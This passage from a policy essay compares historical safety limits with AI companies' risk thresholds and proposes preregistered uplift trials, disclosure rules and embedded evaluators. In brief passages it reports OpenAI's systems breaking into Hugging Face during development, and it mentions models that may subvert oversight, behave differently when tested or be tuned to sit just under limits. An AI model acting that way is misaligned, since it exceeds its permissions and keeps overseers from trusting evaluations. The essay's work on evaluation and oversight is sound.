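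Raising the limit could still have been right, because requiring a license for a machine that anyone can buy elsewhere burdens exporters without protecting anyone. But a change made for that reason does not show that the machine is harmless. By 2002, a reader who saw only the numbers might have wrongly concluded that officials had found computers to be 95 times less dangerous than they once thought.

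The performance score also became a worse measure of what buyers could do, because they could link many small machines, each below the limit, into one powerful system. The government replaced the score in 2006. As algorithms improve, limits on the computing power used to train AI models become outdated in a similar way.

### Chemicals in the workplace

The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, a private association, has published limits for chemicals in workplace air since the 1940s. It described its "threshold limit values" as levels to which nearly all workers could be exposed day after day without harm. In 1971 the US government made several hundred of them legally binding.

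Castleman and Ziem (1988), in *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, found that the committee had relied in important ways on unpublished information from companies for 104 substances, and had no other basis for 15 of those limits. They asked for copies of this information but mostly failed to get them. They also found that Dow and DuPont employees, whom the committee listed as consultants, had taken the lead in developing limits for chemicals their own companies made.

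Two years later, Roach and Rappaport tested the limits against the committee's own evidence in *But They Are Not Thresholds* (1990). They searched the studies the committee had cited in 1976 for cases that reported both how much of a chemical people had breathed and how many had become ill. Only a minority of the studies found no ill effects at or below the limit, and in some, every person exposed at those levels was affected. The limits had little relationship to how often people became ill, but they closely matched the exposures the studies had measured. Roach and Rappaport concluded that the committee had mostly set limits at levels industry was already achieving.

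A committee that sees exposure data mainly from working factories may come to regard those exposures as normal, without anyone acting in bad faith. Limits of this kind are hard to change once they become law. The government tried to update several hundred at once in 1989, but a federal court struck down the new rules in 1992, partly because the agency had not examined the risk of each substance separately. Many of the legal limits from 1971 are still in force.

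### Comparing the cases

| Limit | Who set it | What came later | Time to revise | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment of recombinant DNA | Molecular biologists, then an NIH committee | Expert review, experiments and years without harm | 2.5 years to the first revision, 5 to exempting the main host | Looser |
| Reactor safety rules | Engineers and regulators | A major accident and studies of precursors | 15 years from the first full risk estimate to the reassessment | Tighter |
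| Lead in children's blood | Doctors and health officials | Studies of children without symptoms | About 50 years, in six steps | Tighter |
| Computer exports | US government | Faster computers on general sale | 6 years for a 95-fold rise | Looser |
| Chemicals in workplace air | A private committee with industry consultants | Independent reviews of its evidence | Many legal limits unchanged since 1971 | Varied |

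Direct experiments produced answers quickly. Once the court let the polyoma tests go ahead, the team published results in about a year, while researchers studying children had to wait for them to grow up. Most of the delay in the DNA case came from lawsuits, hearings and the lack of a procedure for revision. But an experiment answers only the question its designers chose, and asking the right specialists can be even faster, as the Falmouth workshop showed.

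In *The Asilomar Conference*, Grace (2015) compared the recombinant DNA episode with efforts to prepare for AI. Grace found the two risks similarly speculative, but thought recombinant DNA was probably less novel because biologists already had experience with mutant organisms, which tended to be feeble, and with species introduced to new continents. There are other important differences. K-12 was the same strain in 1981 as in 1975, so results about it stayed relevant. Nobody was trying to make it escape, whereas people who misuse AI look for weak points that tests missed. The polyoma team could also infect animals with a real virus, but an uplift study has to use a harmless stand-in.

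Precursors were most useful for reactors, where disasters were too rare to count. Estimating risk from precursors works there because engineers know which safety systems remain after a failure and have data on how often each one breaks. For AI, nobody knows how many near misses to expect for each catastrophe. Reactor operators also had a legal duty to report events that did no damage, while the new AI laws mostly cover harm that has already happened. Even for reactors, the first precursor estimate led to a dispute over accident rates that differed widely.

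The studies of lead exposure depended on a harm that was common and measurable. Millions of children had lead in their blood, so researchers could compare their IQ scores without waiting for deaths. Among the AI threats, ordinary cybercrime is the most similar, since attacks are frequent and losses can be measured in money. Biological weapons have no comparable mild harm to measure. Lead also remained the same substance for fifty years, so a study from 1979 still counted as evidence in 2012.

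In the other two cases, limits moved or stayed put for reasons that had little to do with danger. A revised AI threshold may likewise not mean that the company has learned something about the risk, especially since AI companies have rarely cited new data when they reworded theirs. The export case resembles AI most closely in speed, because the technology overtook each limit within a few years. But export officials could measure a computer's performance before it left the country, while a model's abilities depend partly on tools and techniques that users add later. The workplace committee shows what can happen when companies hold much of the evidence and help to set the limit. Roach and Rappaport could check the limits against air samples, but outsiders who want to check a biology threshold have no comparable measurements of who is trying to misuse a model.

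These five cases cannot show whether first limits are usually too strict or too lenient. Historians and critics wrote about them because somebody changed or attacked the limits, and a limit that was right from the start would have drawn less attention. Even a random sample of five would be too small to settle the question. If one of the five limits turned out to be too strict, the true share of first limits that are too strict could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 72 percent.

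The biggest difference is that AI changes while people are still studying it. Early in 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow more than 80-fold in the thirty months the NIH took to make its first revision. The evidence that prompted such a revision would be about models several generations old by the time the new limit took effect.

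## How a threshold could be tested and revised

AI companies have not specified what evidence would require them to change a threshold, and a similar gap delayed the NIH's first revision of its DNA guidelines. Anthropic's policy, for example, establishes who may change a threshold but does not specify this evidence. In March 2025 Anthropic committed to reconsidering all its thresholds whenever it moved to a stronger set of safeguards, but the current policy does not repeat that commitment.

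A procedure for testing and revising a threshold could have six steps:

1. Write the threshold as a measurable prediction.
2. Register the test, and the rule for interpreting it, before collecting any data.
3. Recruit enough people to detect the effect that matters.
4. Publish the result, even if the trial finds nothing.
5. State in advance which results would move the threshold up or down.
6. Repeat the test for new models.

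Most of these steps have precedents. Amazon's team wrote its criteria before collecting data, Active Site's researchers preregistered their main outcome, and the commentary for METR proposed running large trials about twice a year. The rules below for moving a threshold and the numbers in the example are suggestions, not published proposals.

### Turning the wording into a prediction

No trial can refute a threshold that refers only to "significant" help. A company could instead make a testable prediction, for example that once a model matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, people with a science degree will have a success rate on a set of harmless laboratory tasks at least ten percentage points higher with the model than with the internet alone.

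It also separates the choice of the test score at which protections begin from the choice of how large a rise in success counts as dangerous. A trial can show whether models with that score produce that rise, but it can't show whether ten points is the right amount, because that depends on how many people attempt attacks and how much harm is tolerable. Ten points is the rise in Righetti's scenario of 12,000 added deaths a year, and a company that would tolerate less harm should choose a smaller rise.

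Gupta and colleagues argue that even a controlled trial is hard to interpret unless the researchers specify the threshold in advance. Otherwise, a company that dislikes the result can object that the participants were too skilled or the tasks too easy.

Anthropic dropped prespecified evaluations from its policy in 2024. It argued that they might miss new risks or be stricter than the danger required, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. These are good reasons not to write a test into a policy years ahead, but they don't apply to registering a trial a month before it starts. Researchers can still make corrections after registering a trial, such as Active Site's lower pass mark, as long as they disclose them and make them before learning who had used AI.

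Publishing the full registration might reveal too much about how an attack would work. The company could give the complete document to an outside assessor and publish only the sample size, the decision rule and a digital fingerprint of the file. The fingerprint is a short code that would no longer match the file if anyone altered the text.

In Active Site's trial, 6.6 percent of novices succeeded without AI. At that rate, a trial would need about 210 people in each group, nearly three times as many as Active Site had, to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a rise of ten percentage points.

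### A worked update

Suppose experts think there is a 30 percent chance that a model with the stated score gives dangerous uplift. If it does, the trial will detect the uplift 90 percent of the time. If the model gives no uplift, the trial will produce a false alarm 5 percent of the time. After a null result, meaning that the trial detects no uplift, the probability of dangerous uplift is

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 0.04

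After a positive result, it is

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 0.89

Applying the same calculation again gives the effect of further trials:

| Results so far | Probability of dangerous uplift |
|---|---|
| No trial | 30% |
| One null | 4.3% |
| Two independent nulls | 0.5% |
| One positive | 89% |
| One positive and one null | 45% |

After one null result, the probability is 4.3 percent. That is above the action level, which is about 2 percent when a miss is 50 times as bad as needless safeguards. The company should therefore keep its safeguards, even though a large, well-run trial found nothing. A second null result would bring the probability below the action level.

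The second trial helps this much only if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. If both trials use the same weak elicitation or the same unrepresentative participants, the second may well miss the same uplift as the first. Suppose that when the first trial misses the danger, the second also misses it half the time. Two null results would then leave the probability at 2.3 percent, which is still above the action level. A different team should therefore run the second trial, preferably with different tasks.

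The result also depends on the starting estimate. A company that began at 16 percent or below would reach the action level after a single null result, which gives it a reason to choose a low estimate. It should register the estimate along with the test, and take it from a panel whose earlier forecasts outsiders can check. Low statistical power affects the result even more. Active Site's trial had 36 percent power to detect a doubling of the odds. At that power, a null result would lower the probability only from 30 to 22 percent.

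The example treats a model as either dangerous or useless. A model that raised the success rate by five percentage points would produce a positive result a little under half the time in a trial of this size. A company should therefore publish the range of effects consistent with the data, as well as whether the result was positive.

After one positive result, the company should tighten its safeguards at once. There is an 11 percent chance that the result was a false alarm, but the company would need three independent null results to bring the probability of a real effect back below 2 percent.

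### When a new model arrives

Two null results for one model do not show that its successor is below the threshold, because the company doesn't know how much the new model's added abilities help. But the company doesn't have to return to its initial estimate of 30 percent. Much of what it learned still applies, such as how often beginners fail without AI and which steps stop them.

Suppose experts judge that, if the old model was not dangerous, there is a 10 percent chance that the improvements make the new one dangerous. Adding the 0.5 percent chance that the old model was dangerous all along brings the chance that the new model is dangerous to a little over 10 percent. That is well above the action level, so safeguards should apply until the company has tested the new model. One null result would be enough, because it would lower the probability to about 1.2 percent. If quicker tests showed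 that the new model was barely better than the old one, experts might put the added chance at 1 percent, and no new trial would be necessary.

A positive result carries over more fully, since a successor can usually do whatever the old model could.

A company needs to test a model against autonomy thresholds while it is still being developed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of the final version could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

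### Rules for moving the threshold

A company could publish a table like this one before its first trial:

| Evidence | Change |
|---|---|
| A trial finds a ten-point rise with a model below the stated score | Lower the score |
| Two independent trials find no such rise with a model at or above the stated score | Raise the score, but not above that of the model tested |
| More people attempt attacks than the company assumed | Reduce the rise that counts as dangerous |
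| Fewer people attempt attacks than the company assumed | Increase that rise, if safeguards are not hiding attempts |
| A competitor releases a similar model without safeguards | None |

A competitor's release may affect what a company can achieve by holding back its own model, but it is not evidence that the ability is less dangerous. Similarly, the widespread sale of faster computers was not evidence that exporting them was safe.

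### Publishing every result

Researchers in many fields tend to leave null results unpublished because they seem uninteresting, but AI companies may be tempted to publish only null results, because a null lets them release a model with fewer restrictions. Suppose a company can run up to three trials in private and publishes only a null. A dangerous model would then produce at least one null 27 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for a single trial. A reader who knew about this practice and saw the published null should put the probability that the model is dangerous at about 10 percent, more than twice the figure for a single registered trial.

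A company also has to publish enough detail for others to repeat the calculation, including the number of people and successes in each group, what the control group could use, and how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. STREAM is a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations. According to Gupta and colleagues, the work on STREAM found no single model report that met the standard's criteria. A reporting standard makes published trials easier to judge and compare, but readers also need a public register to know which trials a company started and never reported.

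### Who holds the evidence

The companies hold most of the data. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson and colleagues call for tiered disclosure, in which different audiences see different amounts of detail, and for institutions that can keep risk estimates up to date. The closest existing arrangement so far is having outside assessors work inside the companies.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like" access. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it lets evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero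 (2026) writes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports but can require redactions.

For its November review of Anthropic's Risk Report, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Such disclosures let readers know when a conclusion depends on hidden evidence, though they still cannot check that evidence. For an uplift trial, the company and the assessor could agree beforehand that the group sizes, success counts and decision rule cannot be redacted. Active Site published this information without revealing how to make a weapon.

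At OpenAI, outsiders have less access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own training or oversight, or that of their successors. Apollo may explain publicly how OpenAI's conditions limited its work.

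Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms in more detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will review OpenAI's tests for behavior such as deception. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can request redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report.

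In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the program falls short of Altman's promise.

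The OpenAI assessments cover alignment, safeguards and monitoring, which are mostly relevant to autonomy. OpenAI does not list uplift trials among them. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which helped create the virology test and is better placed to judge a biology threshold. Neither company gives its assessors a vote on where a threshold is set.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September, adds a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month. An auditor can easily check whether a company followed its own policy, but checking whether the threshold is in the right place is harder because it requires a claim that evidence could contradict. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying"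 and "auditing" is premature, since companies do not make structured, standardized claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify.

### The planned standards body

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up an organization that could write such claims. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that they are modeling it on the US self-regulator for brokers and investment firms. That regulator answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency. But The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the AI companies plan to proceed without government oversight and hope to launch the body by early 2027.

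According to 李's Chinese account of that story, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and certify auditors. Its planners have not agreed on whether it should run tests itself. They do not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models at first, although nobody can tighten an open model's safeguards after release.

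A shared body could make trials comparable and stop a company from choosing a convenient test. But its founders would be setting limits for their own products, much as chemical companies helped set limits for workplace air. As a safeguard, a company could be allowed to tighten a threshold alone but need an independent panel's agreement to loosen one. The panel would hold the registrations and raw data, and a public authority would choose the action level. Singer and colleagues propose that government bodies verify companies' claims, but warn that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

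Such a panel may be hard to keep independent because so few people are qualified. METR is assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its founder, Beth Barnes, was on a list of possible scientific advisers to the new body, although the planners had not approached everyone on the list.

### Cost and the incentive not to look

At Active Site's cost per participant, a trial with 420 people would cost about $5 million, and two would cost about $10 million. The leading companies can afford this, but a nonprofit would struggle to, and skilled staff are scarcer than money. Companies could save both money and staff by sharing a control group. Four separate trials with 210 people in each group would need 1,680 participants, while four AI groups and one shared internet group would need 1,050, although anything unusual about the shared group would distort all four results. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI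 have cooperated in a similar way before, when all four gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

A company whose model already has safeguards has a reason to pay for trials, because null results would let it remove them. If the model has no safeguards, the company has a reason to avoid trials, since the only change they could lead to is a requirement to add some. Applying the action level before any testing corrects this, because a company that has not done an adequate trial must then keep safeguards on any model whose estimated danger is above 2 percent. Someone outside the company has to make that estimate, because the company would otherwise choose a figure below 2 percent.

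Delays in publication can also serve a company's interests. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI wants assessors to allow time to fix problems before they publish. This is reasonable for a jailbreak that others could copy, but an uplift result gives an attacker much less to copy, so a long delay would mainly protect the company. If the company changes the model in the meantime, as Amazon did after its radiological finding, it should publish the results from before and after the change.

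### Numbers or reviewed arguments

Anthropic has moved from fixed tests toward "a strong argument" for safety because it found listing the controls for future models in advance "overly rigid".

A written argument can combine trials, red-team findings and evidence about safeguards, and its authors can replace a test once models are too capable for it to be useful. It can also cover dangers that no trial measures, such as sabotage by a model. Review can lead to corrections in the argument. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument about automated research, then published an updated review and expected Anthropic to change the public report to match.

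The weakness is that somebody has to decide whether an argument is strong. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and thinks third parties should ultimately judge which arguments are adequate. For now, its own executives decide, and reviewers who disagree can publish their objections but can't stop a release.

Numbers are useful because they make a disagreement specific and a convenient reinterpretation easier to see. METR's figure of 1.97, from one indicator of Anthropic's acceleration, did not settle whether the company had crossed its threshold, but it showed outsiders how close the question was, which they could not have seen from a phrase like "dramatic acceleration" alone.

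However, a precise number can measure the wrong thing. For example, o3's high virology score was a poor guide to how much it would help beginners in the laboratory. Companies may also train their models to stay just under a limit. Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on the best methods for modeling AI risk, so a regulator that demanded numbers today would probably be unable to compare them.

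A company could use both by registering a prediction for each claim in its argument that a trial can test. If a prediction failed, the company would have to treat the argument as inadequate until repaired. This would suit biology and cyber best, since their thresholds depend on claims about what people or models can do in a laboratory or on a network. Few claims about misaligned AI can be tested this way, because a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Reviewers of those claims need deep access to the models a company uses internally, but Transluce may not publish results about those models.
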